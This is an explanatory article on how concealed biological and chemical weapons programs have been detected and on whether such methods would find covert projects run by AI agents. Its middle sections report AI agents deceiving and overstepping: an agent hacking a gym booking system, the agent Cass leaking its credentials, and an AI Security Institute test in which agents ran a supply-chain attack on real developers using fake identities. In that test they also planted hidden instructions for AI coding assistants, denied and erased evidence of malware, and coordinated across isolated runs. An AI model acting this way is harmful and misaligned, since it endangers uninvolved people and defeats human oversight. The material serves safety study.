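# Detecting concealed biological and chemical weapons programs, and what this implies for finding covert projects directed by AI

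## Concealed weapons programs and what it means to detect one

A concealed program is an organised effort to develop or make prohibited weapons while denying or disguising it. States have hidden biological and chemical weapons programs behind vaccine plants, pesticide factories and trading companies, and at least one religious group has run its own. Biological weapons spread disease-causing microbes or toxins (poisons that living things produce). Chemical weapons use manufactured toxic compounds to injure or kill. Two treaties ban both kinds of weapon, and for half a century governments, inspectors and intelligence agencies have tried to find out who is cheating, with very mixed results. Their record also bears on whether anyone would notice a covert project that AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal) ran through hired contractors and ordinary markets.

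### What a program consists of

A weapons program extends well beyond the laboratory. Researchers choose and study an agent, the microbe, toxin or chemical that does the harm. A plant then produces it in quantity, staff at a test site study how it behaves once released, and workers fill it into bombs, shells or spray tanks. A state that can make a chemical agent is still several steps from a usable weapon, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for the US Congress. Each step requires people, buildings and purchases that outsiders could notice.

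Even a very large weapons program can stay partly hidden. The Soviet biological program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities, according to Smithson, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). Smithson, a weapons researcher, visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists. Outsiders had only a partial picture of the program until 1989, when the first high-level defector got out.

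Much of the explanation is that the equipment, materials and knowledge involved are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and weapons uses. Industry grows microbes in tanks called fermenters to make medicines, dairy products, alcoholic drinks and biofuels, and Smithson points out that the same tanks could serve a weapons program. Chemical weapons share many of their ingredients with pesticides and pharmaceuticals. A dual-use cover story is therefore often true but incomplete. Many of the Soviet plants did make veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some of them for export, so the products a visitor saw would have been genuine. As the Office of Technology Assessment wrote of chemical plants, "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability."

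Biological programs pose a further problem because defending against a disease takes much the same work as spreading it. To develop a vaccine, researchers need the dangerous microbe and a good understanding of how it infects people. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable". US programs have raised the same difficulty. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret US projects that included a small production facility and tests of Soviet-designed bomblets. The agencies said the work was defensive and lawful. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) recounts that these capabilities, combined with the secrecy, still raised doubts at home and abroad about whether the United States took the treaty seriously.

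### Two treaties, one inspectorate

That treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. The BWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, or to help anyone else get them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states.

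The ban allows a state to keep dangerous microbes if protective or other peaceful work justifies the type and the amount, so a stock of anthrax samples may be legal or a breach depending on its purpose. Koblentz notes that the convention neither prohibits research nor defines what counts as research or as protective.

The BWC has no inspectorate. A member with doubts about another can consult it or ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can block the request. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the inspections were too weak to find clandestine work and so invasive that they would put commercial and military secrets at risk. Koblentz traces both complaints to the same problem, which is that the protections honest states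 demand for their secrets also help other states hide violations.

Talks about compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention continue. In August 2026 a working group finished the second-last session of a four-year process with five negotiating days left to complete its report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. When the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded it that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

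The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is much more demanding. It too allows toxic chemicals for some purposes, but it bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. New members have 30 days to declare what they hold. They must destroy their weapons stocks, and destroy or convert the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives the declarations, oversees the destruction and inspects chemical plants that handle listed substances.

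Those routine inspections go to sites that the state itself has declared, so a state can hide a site from them by not declaring it. The treaty therefore also lets any member ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another member state, whether or not the site was declared. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* overview describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. However, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that the procedures let the inspected state negotiate how much the inspectors see, and no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

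Another inspectorate important to this history is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. It worked until 1998, and UNMOVIC succeeded it.

UNSCOM's experience is part of a dispute about whether anyone could police the BWC. Koblentz is pessimistic. He writes that even advocates of inspections concede that a regime tolerable to industry and the military would probably not detect violations reliably. They reply that a small chance of exposure is enough to deter. He thinks this holds only if biological weapons are of little use to anyone, and that states bent on overturning the existing order do see a use for them. Smithson draws the opposite lesson from Iraq, where UNSCOM uncovered a biological program scattered among dual-use sites despite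 a large effort to hide it. She concludes that the conventional wisdom that biological inspections cannot work is wrong. The two positions are closer than they look, because UNSCOM operated in a defeated country on the Security Council's orders, with far wider powers than the draft protocol offered. Its success is therefore better evidence of what inspectors can do with access than of how much access sovereign states will grant.

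### From suspicion to attribution

People often say that a program "was detected" when they mean quite different things, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

Suspicion is a belief that someone may be running a program. It can rest on a rival's motives or a defector's rumour, and doesn't by itself show where to look. Detection is having good reason to look at a particular place or group. An analyst who picks one factory out of a thousand because of an odd purchase has detected something but not yet proved anything. Confirmation is proof that convinces outsiders, including governments reluctant to be convinced. Attribution is knowing who ordered, paid for and directed the work.

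In Syria, well-founded suspicion of undeclared chemical weapons lasted twelve years before a change of government led to confirmation. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, but from 2014 onward the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. This remained true for a decade, even though inspectors were already engaged and the CWC is better policed than the Biological Weapons Convention. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN News, 2026) covers the Security Council meeting that followed.

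Even then, attribution was still disputed. Britain's delegate called the find further proof that Assad had set out to deceive the world, while Russia's objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. The accounting was also unfinished. A United Nations official briefed the Council again after a meeting with Syria's ambassador on 28 August, and still described the open questions as "of serious concern".

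Official suspicion can also be strong but mistaken. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council there could be "no doubt" that Iraq had biological weapons. Koblentz reports in *Living Weapons*, his 2009 book on biological warfare, that every American allegation about Iraqi biological activity at that time turned out to be wrong.

The stages can also happen out of order. A nerve agent attack can confirm that somebody has chemical weapons before anyone has found the workshop or the culprit. A biological attack may not confirm even that somebody has biological weapons, because disease outbreaks also happen naturally and investigators must first show that there was an attack.

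### Biological, chemical and nuclear programs as targets

A signature is an observable trace that distinguishes a prohibited activity from lawful ones. Nuclear programs have the most signatures and biological programs the fewest, for partly physical and partly legal reasons.

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either is a large industrial undertaking. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that the cheapest open program producing one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger clandestine program could cost 10 to 50 times as much. Production on that scale leaves many traces. States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons are also barred from running uninspected plants that handle nuclear material, apart from a narrow exception for military uses such as submarine propulsion. Finding a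 secret plant is therefore close to conclusive evidence of a weapons program, even if its owners claim another purpose. Still, before 1991 Western intelligence agencies missed an entire Iraqi effort to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation.

Chemical programs are cheaper, costing tens of millions of dollars for a substantial arsenal by the same 1993 estimates. They are also harder to pick out, because civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one and vary so much in layout that equipment alone is a poor guide to a plant's purpose. No technology of the time could detect production from outside the fence with high reliability.

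A chemical program is hard to identify from a distance, but an inspector who reaches the right room in time can confirm it fairly easily. Most chemical warfare agents have almost no civilian use, so a sample that contains one is strong evidence of weapons work. Breakdown products are harder to interpret. A single one may equally come from a lawful pesticide, though the full set associated with a particular process points clearly to weapons work.

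Biological weapons programs are hard to find and hard to distinguish from peaceful work. The buildings can be small and ordinary. The agents are so potent that a program doesn't need a large stockpile, and an arsenal might cost under $10 million, again in the 1993 figures. Satellites are of limited help because the facilities have what Smithson calls "scant exterior visual signatures", and telling peaceful from military work is barely easier inside the buildings. Laboratory tests can identify minute traces of a microbe, perhaps even after the work has stopped. But a vaccine institute has an innocent reason to hold the same microbe, so a positive result may not show why it was there.

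The later stages of a biological program, such as field tests and the preparation of spraying equipment, are probably easier to spot than production, though work on biological pesticides can look similar. For these reasons the Office of Technology Assessment advised combining many kinds of data and put particular weight on agents, defectors and whistleblowers.

One reassurance in that 1993 study no longer holds. The biotechnology industry was then "still in its infancy", so investigators had relatively few lawful activities to distinguish from unlawful ones. After three decades of growth, a biological weapons program has more lawful activities to hide among. Chemical analysis and satellite imagery have advanced over the same period, but they have done little to address the underlying problem that lawful and unlawful work look alike.

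### The main cases

Six concealed programs supply most of the evidence on how detection works and fails.

- **Soviet Union.** From the early 1970s, while a founding member of the BWC, it hid the largest known biological weapons program behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.
- **Iraq.** It concealed a biological program before the 1991 Gulf War and went on denying to UNSCOM until 1995 that it had produced such weapons.
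- **Aum Shinrikyo.** This Japanese religious movement secretly made the nerve agent sarin in the early 1990s and killed people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.
- **South Africa.** The apartheid-era military ran a chemical and biological program, Project Coast, through front companies (businesses that hide the real buyer or purpose) from 1981 into the early 1990s.
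- **Libya.** In the 1980s it built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta that it described as a pharmaceutical factory, and it renounced its chemical program in 2003.
- **Syria.** Assad's government declared a chemical arsenal in 2013 and kept part of the program hidden until it fell in 2024.

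## What an AI-directed covert project would be

People planned all six of those programs, and at least some of them knew what the work was for. A project is AI-directed if AI agents do the planning, hiring and purchasing, whether or not a person set the goal. It is covert if the agents or someone behind them disguises its purpose. People might still do nearly all the physical work, but as contractors paid for individual tasks, and none of them would need to be told the project's purpose.

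The evidence on how AI agents would handle a covert project comes from miscellaneous small tasks, an online mug shop and a security test that went wrong.

### Neighbouring cases

Someone who uses AI as a tool for a crime is not running an AI-directed project. They might have a chatbot draft letters or look up suppliers, but they still pick the partners, place the orders and know the purpose, so investigators can look for a criminal in the usual ways. The distinction becomes less clear as people hand over more of the steps. One way to draw the line is to call a project AI-directed only if agents would carry on the hiring and buying if the person vanished halfway through.

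A state that secretly develops advanced AI is a different problem, because there people run the project and the AI is what they hide. To find such a program, investigators would look for specialised chips, large data centres and the electricity they consume. An AI-directed project needs none of these on its own premises, because its agents can run on a commercial service.

Of the activities that resemble an AI-directed covert project, lawful businesses run by AI agents are the most likely to confuse an investigator. Both hire strangers, open accounts and buy equipment, and an outsider can't tell them apart until something reveals the purpose. This is the dual-use problem applied to the buyer rather than to equipment such as fermenters. The more such businesses there are, the less an investigator learns from finding that an agent placed an order.

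### A hidden human, or none

AI-directed projects come in two variants, and the difference matters for almost every method of detection.

In the hidden-human variant, a person sets the goal, supplies the money and conceals their role. At least one person knows the purpose and could confess, boast or make a mistake. This variant requires agents that comply with a harmful request. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the training is not reliable. In simulations published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents helped users commit fraud and coached people into disclosing confidential information. The researchers present these staged scenarios as early warnings.

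In the no-human variant, an agent adopts a covert project as a means to some other goal, without anyone asking for the project. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Inside AI Policy, 2026) relays media reports of a very small example at a gym in Australia. A user told an agent to get a place in an early-morning class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and removed another person's reservation, which the user had not intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior", meaning that the agent grants the wish in a way the wisher did not expect.

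"No human" is shorthand, because somebody still owns the account and pays for the computing, as the gym-goer presumably did. An investigator who traces the project to that person has found someone who may be responsible for it but knows nothing about it.

### Agents with money, accounts and hired hands

RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened on 1 February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* describes it as otherwise similar to ordinary freelance platforms. People list their skills and location. Agents search the listings through a software interface, assign tasks, and pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied to the value of ordinary money) once the work is done, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Built In later put registrations at close to 600,000.

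The number of people registered on RentAHuman is a poor guide to how much work they complete. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that when the site claimed more than 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. About 70 agents were connected to the site at the time. One job, a $40 pickup from the US Postal Service, drew 30 applicants but remained undone. An Ars Technica reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke.

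Rentahuman itself is more confident. It describes live deployments that range from data collection for robotics firms to an AI-managed laundromat, and presents them as a way to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. But the company has a service to sell, and it gives no completion rates. In its early months a great many people have been willing to sign up to take instructions from software, but it is much less clear whether agents can turn that willingness into finished work.

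Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) recounts an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave an AI agent called Cass an email address, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. Asked to report a pothole in London, Cass found the right address and filed a complaint. Without being told to, it then wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name.

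Cass also set up a business. It designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online store without being told how. Fry's team then told Cass they would delete it unless it made a sale by nine the next morning. It emailed a newspaper's technology editor, pitched the mug to the Science Museum and sent out many posts, but sold nothing.

Cass did poorly at other tasks too. When sent to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but failed the website's checks against automated buyers and ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs. It was worse at keeping secrets. The team introduced an engineer called George, who was really Fry using another phone number, and told Cass to share nothing sensitive with him. George claimed that someone was about to wipe Cass's memory and that it could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass gave him its usernames, passwords and access keys, then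 posted them on a public website.

A covert program that relied on an agent like Cass for purchasing would not stay concealed for long. Cass was good at writing to people and opening accounts, but bad at getting past checks, closing a sale and resisting persuasion by a plausible stranger. It was also a single demonstration, built by two people with freely available software. An incident in a British government test that used a stronger model is better evidence of how long an agent can keep up a deception.

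### The AI Security Institute incident

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, which used a total of 122 runs of seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In each run an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving protected data.

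Most of the runs went as planned, but in 10, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the test, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the serious conduct occurred in one run of Mythos 5. After its permitted attempts had failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the agent then searched GitHub for the project it thought the machine was downloading. If it could get harmful code into that project, the machine would download the code and let the agent in. Security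 specialists call this a supply-chain attack. The agent chose the wrong project, and the developers it targeted had no connection with the test.

Projects of this kind accept changes from strangers only after a maintainer reviews them, so the agent needed a person's approval. It researched the maintainers, opened an account and submitted the code. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent submitted a rewritten version and used a second account, posing as another human user, to vouch for it. It emailed both maintainers under invented names. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the discussion.

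Then another GitHub user warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed it had included the harmful part by accident, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. It prepared another endorsement from its second account and planned to wait a few minutes before posting it, so that the support would look independent. A timeline from the institute's technical report, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Deutscher's (2026) *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

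Agents in separate runs also began to cooperate, although the institute had isolated the runs. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what the first agent had left. The Record reports that one agent also wrote rules for the others on sharing limited resources. A covert effort could therefore continue after the run that started it had ended, without any person passing on the work.

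#### What exposed it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. The alert came from general monitoring because the institute had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran. The earliest of the 19 actions had taken place three days before the alert.

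People outside the institute had already stopped the attack from working. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment made for the purpose, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI judges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

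These outsiders rejected the code without needing to know who had written it. AISI could tie the accounts to Mythos 5 because it was running the agent and had a record of every step, and it then notified GitHub and the affected users. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, credits Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, with exposing the attempt. It still wrongly states that a British government lab developed the AI, which was developed by Anthropic and was being tested by the lab.

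#### The institute's caveats

AISI has good reason to ask readers to interpret the incident with caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models ran under conditions unavailable to the public. No agent broke out of its isolated test system. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that set-up. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and it cannot tell from a few events how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

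The task was also faulty in a number of runs, because the institute had misconfigured the instructions. The intended route appeared to be off limits, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. The institute also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. The faulty instructions only partly explain what happened, since in some runs agents went outside the test even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

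The remaining caveat is that the agent may not have believed the developers were real. In August AISI called the picture mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model wrote "GitHub is genuinely real" in its reasoning, yet seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If it did, the incident is weaker evidence about how agents treat people.

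AISI's researchers later tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task cannot process its whole history at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a written summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it direct questions about the situation.

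With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people, though for some of them this mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

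The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Every clearly invalid argument they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore continue. Anthropic's hypothesis is "momentum": the summaries and the model's own earlier actions imply that somebody has already approved the current course. The two accounts are compatible, and both make it less convincing to excuse the behaviour as a simple mistake about the setting. Much of the evidence consists of the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify, and all of it comes from simulated security challenges.

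More than one model behaved this way. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
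| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results it received were fabricated.

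The models also differed in why they held back. Some mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. Ordinary sign-up checks therefore stop some agents, as they stopped Cass from buying paperclips, but Mythos 5 got past GitHub's checks in July.

#### Whose project was it?

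Experts disagree about how much of the incident to attribute to the agent. It was the third disclosure of its kind in three weeks, after others from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* collected several reactions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the phrase "going rogue" because she thinks it hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm, which is the hidden-human variant. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes something closer to the no-human variant. He stresses that agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised, even though the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it.

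Both are partly right. AISI's staff set the goal, chose the permissive conditions and had no live monitoring. They did not intend to deceive a software maintainer, and they did not know about the deception until the alert. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people must answer for agents because people create them and give them tasks. That seems sound as a rule about liability, but it does little to help an investigator find a project whose owner is unaware of it.

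The incident still falls well short of an AI-directed project as defined above. It lasted days, relied on persuading people, and did not involve hiring contractors or fitting out buildings.

### A test of transfer

Transfer is how well a detection method that worked on weapons programs would work on AI-directed projects. Four questions help to judge it, each about something the method may depend on.

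1. Does it depend on a person who knows the purpose? The Soviet defector of 1989 was such a person. An AI-directed project may have one, or none.
2. Does it depend on a distinctive material? A method that looks for traces of nerve gas should work equally well on a project run by AI, provided the project uses such a material.
3. Does it depend on an identifiable buyer? Behind the front companies of South Africa's Project Coast stood an army. Behind an agent's purchase there may be a false name, or a real customer who has no idea what the agent is doing.
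4. Does it depend on a place that someone may enter? A laboratory has an address no matter who pays the rent. The right to go in is less certain, because the weapons treaties create obligations between states, and a private tenant is a matter for the police or a regulator, who normally need a reason.

Many methods depend on more than one of these, so the answer is usually a matter of degree. The AISI incident shows how the questions apply in practice. Nobody who knew of the deception could have reported it, and the names on the accounts were false, so methods that rely on an informant or a known buyer would have found nothing. But anyone could examine the code, which served the same purpose as a distinctive material. AISI's staff could also inspect its own test systems at will, so those systems were equivalent to a place that someone is allowed to enter.

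The comparison with malicious code makes detection look easier than it is in one respect. Analysts can identify malicious code by running it in a safe environment and watching what it does, but they can't tell whether a dual-use fermenter is meant for weapons by watching it run.

The questions also do not cover traces that only AI agents leave, such as the records of the company that supplies the AI, because they measure how well old detection methods would still work.

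### A hypothetical laboratory

Suppose an AI agent spends $1 million in a year to fit out a laboratory that nobody has declared to any authority. It works through 20 contractors and 60 suppliers, and none of them knows what the laboratory is for. In the hidden-human variant, one person knows but has no contact with any of the 80, while in the no-human variant nobody knows.

The agent's spending averages $12,500 per contractor or supplier, and it takes on about five new suppliers and fewer than two new contractors a month. A small lawful company moving into new premises could easily have the same figures. A laboratory is also only the beginning of a weapons program, so an investigator who finds this one early may find nothing clearly illegal.

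The laboratory example assumes more competence than agents have so far shown in public. Cass could not buy paperclips, and the agent in the AISI incident spent more than a day attacking the wrong project. The example is meant for comparing detection methods, not for predicting what agents will soon be able to do. Less competent agents would presumably be easier to catch, since they would leak passwords, repeat orders and write to people they had no reason to contact.

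The laboratory looks exposed on some of the four questions and well hidden on others. It has an address, and sixty suppliers have a customer's name on file, though the name may be false or belong to someone who knows nothing about the project. Whether the laboratory ever buys a distinctive material depends on its purpose, and at most one person could explain the project.

Contractors who don't know what a project is for can still notice that something is odd. The maintainer in July rejected the code without knowing who had written it or why, and each of the 80 contractors and suppliers could likewise refuse a job or an order. But his refusal protected only his own project. The agent revised its code, brought in a second false identity and kept going. If a supplier turns down a strange order and tells no one, the agent can place it with another supplier.

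## Visible traces: buildings, emissions and accidents

A weapons laboratory needs a physical site, so the search for weapons programs has often begun with what outsiders can observe: the building, anything that leaks out of it and, after an accident, the people who fall ill. Outsiders can detect these signs without an insider's help, but only if the site looks different from lawful sites nearby, and biological weapons sites mostly haven't looked different.

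### What analysts look for

*Iraqi BW Capabilities* (GulfLINK, 1996) is a good guide to the usual signs of biological warfare (BW) work. American analysts wrote it shortly before the 1991 Gulf War to record which Iraqi sites they suspected and why, and the Pentagon later released it through GulfLINK, its archive of Gulf War documents. The analysts looked at security, such as the triple fences around the laboratories at Salman Pak, near Baghdad. They studied roofs for vents, stacks and filters, since people who handle dangerous microbes need to stop the air from carrying them outside. At Taji they noted a probable incinerator. They also looked for refrigerated bunkers, because many biological agents spoil in the heat. At a suspected test site, analysts would look for a grid of posts or sampling stations on open ground, which lets staff measure how a cloud spreads.

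All of these features have innocent uses. Vaccine plants filter their air and burn their waste, and armies fence off many kinds of sites.

Until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, analysts knew of only two refrigerated bunkers, both at Salman Pak, according to a second document from GulfLINK (1996). They then searched other ammunition depots for the same design with cooling equipment, and the prewar report lists 17. Most of the bunkers had stood since the late 1970s, but nobody had picked them out until analysts had a design to look for. Matching the design proved little about what a bunker was used for. In a message of 12 December 1990, also in GulfLINK, analysts acknowledged that Iraq might be using the bunkers to cool electronics, fuel-air explosives or guided weapons.

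Analysts treated the security at an infant formula plant in Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, as part of the evidence that the plant was hiding something, calling it "inconsistent with a facility producing infant formula". But a dictatorship at war with its neighbours may also guard places where it has nothing to hide.

### The 1991 target list

American and allied aircraft bombed the suspected sites in January and February 1991, and UN inspectors later established what each one had been. Comparing the target list with the inspectors' findings is therefore an unusually good test of what outsiders had known.

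The bombing campaign began with four suspected research and production sites: Salman Pak, Taji and two plants at Abu Ghraib. Analysts found a fifth, at Latifiyah, only in the first week of February, when the campaign was well under way. The date comes from *Iraqi BW*, a set of answers that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave on 15 February.

The bombing left Iraq's main biological production plant undamaged, because the plant was not among the facilities analysts knew about. GulfLINK's *Iraq's Chemical and Biological Warfare Capability* (1996) reports that by the middle of March bombs had destroyed 11 of the 13 important buildings at the five sites and severely damaged the other two. They had also destroyed 19 refrigerated bunkers, leaving only two that analysts had noticed too late. A further assessment in GulfLINK, dated 22 March, stated that all "known" facilities except those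 two bunkers were gone, and estimated that rebuilding the whole biological system would cost $100 million to $200 million and take five to eight years.

Smithson has compared the targets with what inspectors found. The table sets her findings beside the wartime documents.

| Site | What analysts believed | What it was | Bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak | Confirmed biological weapons site | Research, production and filling of weapons | Yes |
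| Taji | Suspected production site | Production site | Yes |
| Al Muthanna | Chemical weapons plant | Also a biological research, testing and filling site | Yes, for its chemical work |
| Al Hakam | Not identified | Main production plant | No |
| Al Daura | Civilian vaccine plant | Made botulinum toxin from late 1990 | No |
| Al Fudaliyah | Not on the list | Made aflatoxin, another toxin | Not a listed target |
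| Al Kindi, Abu Ghraib | Suspected production site | Veterinary vaccine plant | Apparently |
| Latifiyah | Suspected production site | Not a production site | Yes |
| Infant formula plant, Abu Ghraib | Suspected production site | Not involved | Yes |

("Apparently" for Al Kindi because the American documents refer only to a vaccine plant at Abu Ghraib, which is where Al Kindi was.)

Smithson names five sites that produced biological agents. The American list of suspected sites also had five, but only Salman Pak and Taji are on both lists.

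Al Hakam was a conspicuous site, covering about three kilometres by six in the desert south of Baghdad. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, the UN inspectors' history of the Iraqi programs, describes a two-metre fence topped with barbed wire, with guard towers at the corners and along the sides. Smithson adds that the layout resembled that of Al Muthanna, which analysts already knew well.

Iraq disguised the place by painting the buildings khaki, putting up dummy buildings and making six decoy sites for the cold stores. In 1990 workers also planted wheat, barley, alfalfa and eucalyptus. The engineers in charge told inspectors that they had used no outside contractors.

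Poor safety may also have helped conceal Al Hakam. The site was fenced, but its two production sheds, built in 1988, had no provision for containing biological hazards, so they lacked the elaborate air handling that analysts associated with such work. Al Daura was the only manufacturing plant in Iraq with high-level containment. Analysts knew about it, but it was a civilian vaccine factory without heavy security. Iraq converted it to make botulinum toxin in September 1990, and a change of use inside an existing building need not alter anything visible from above. The infant formula plant had both heavy security and an air-filtration system, but it was not part of a weapons program.

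Some of the prewar information was also out of date. The analysts placed a fermenter at Taji based on earlier reports. Iraq later told the inspectors that it had moved a fermenter of the same size from Taji to Al Hakam in late 1988, along with a production line from Al Kindi. If this is true, bombers attacked sites from which Iraq had removed the equipment two years earlier.

The analysts had good reason to suspect that Iraq had biological weapons, but they were poor at finding the sites. The DIA correctly believed that Iraq had anthrax and botulinum toxin and had put both into weapons, although it described the claim about weapons as "assessment and not based upon positive information". Just before the war Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It hid them at two air bases, by a canal and in a railway tunnel, where the bombing missed them. The DIA could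 not confirm that any of the refrigerated bunkers had ever held biological material. It also believed that Iraq had at least a tonne of dried anthrax, but Smithson reports that Iraq made only liquid agents before 1991.

After the war the United States gave UNSCOM satellite images and photographs from U-2 spy planes. American photo interpreters at first objected when inspectors found things that contradicted their analysis. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chief, arranged for the two groups to review the pictures together. The interpretations improved once people who had been inside the buildings explained what they had seen, but this method requires that inspectors have already been let in.

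### The island that did not fit the pattern

The American analysts who studied Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, made the opposite mistake. The island was the Soviet program's open-air test site, where the military exposed animals, including rodents and monkeys, to anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

German intelligence files from the Second World War had already indicated that the island was a biological test site. Reconnaissance photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security consistent with a military installation, and five test areas with towers. A 1965 American intelligence report reviewed the evidence but did not identify the island as a biological weapons test site. Smithson lists the reasons. The test grids were small and poorly defined, and did not resemble those at the Soviet chemical proving ground or at American proving grounds. The island lacked a sophisticated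 airstrip. An inhabited island with 35 buildings was also only three miles away, which presumably seemed too close for releasing germs.

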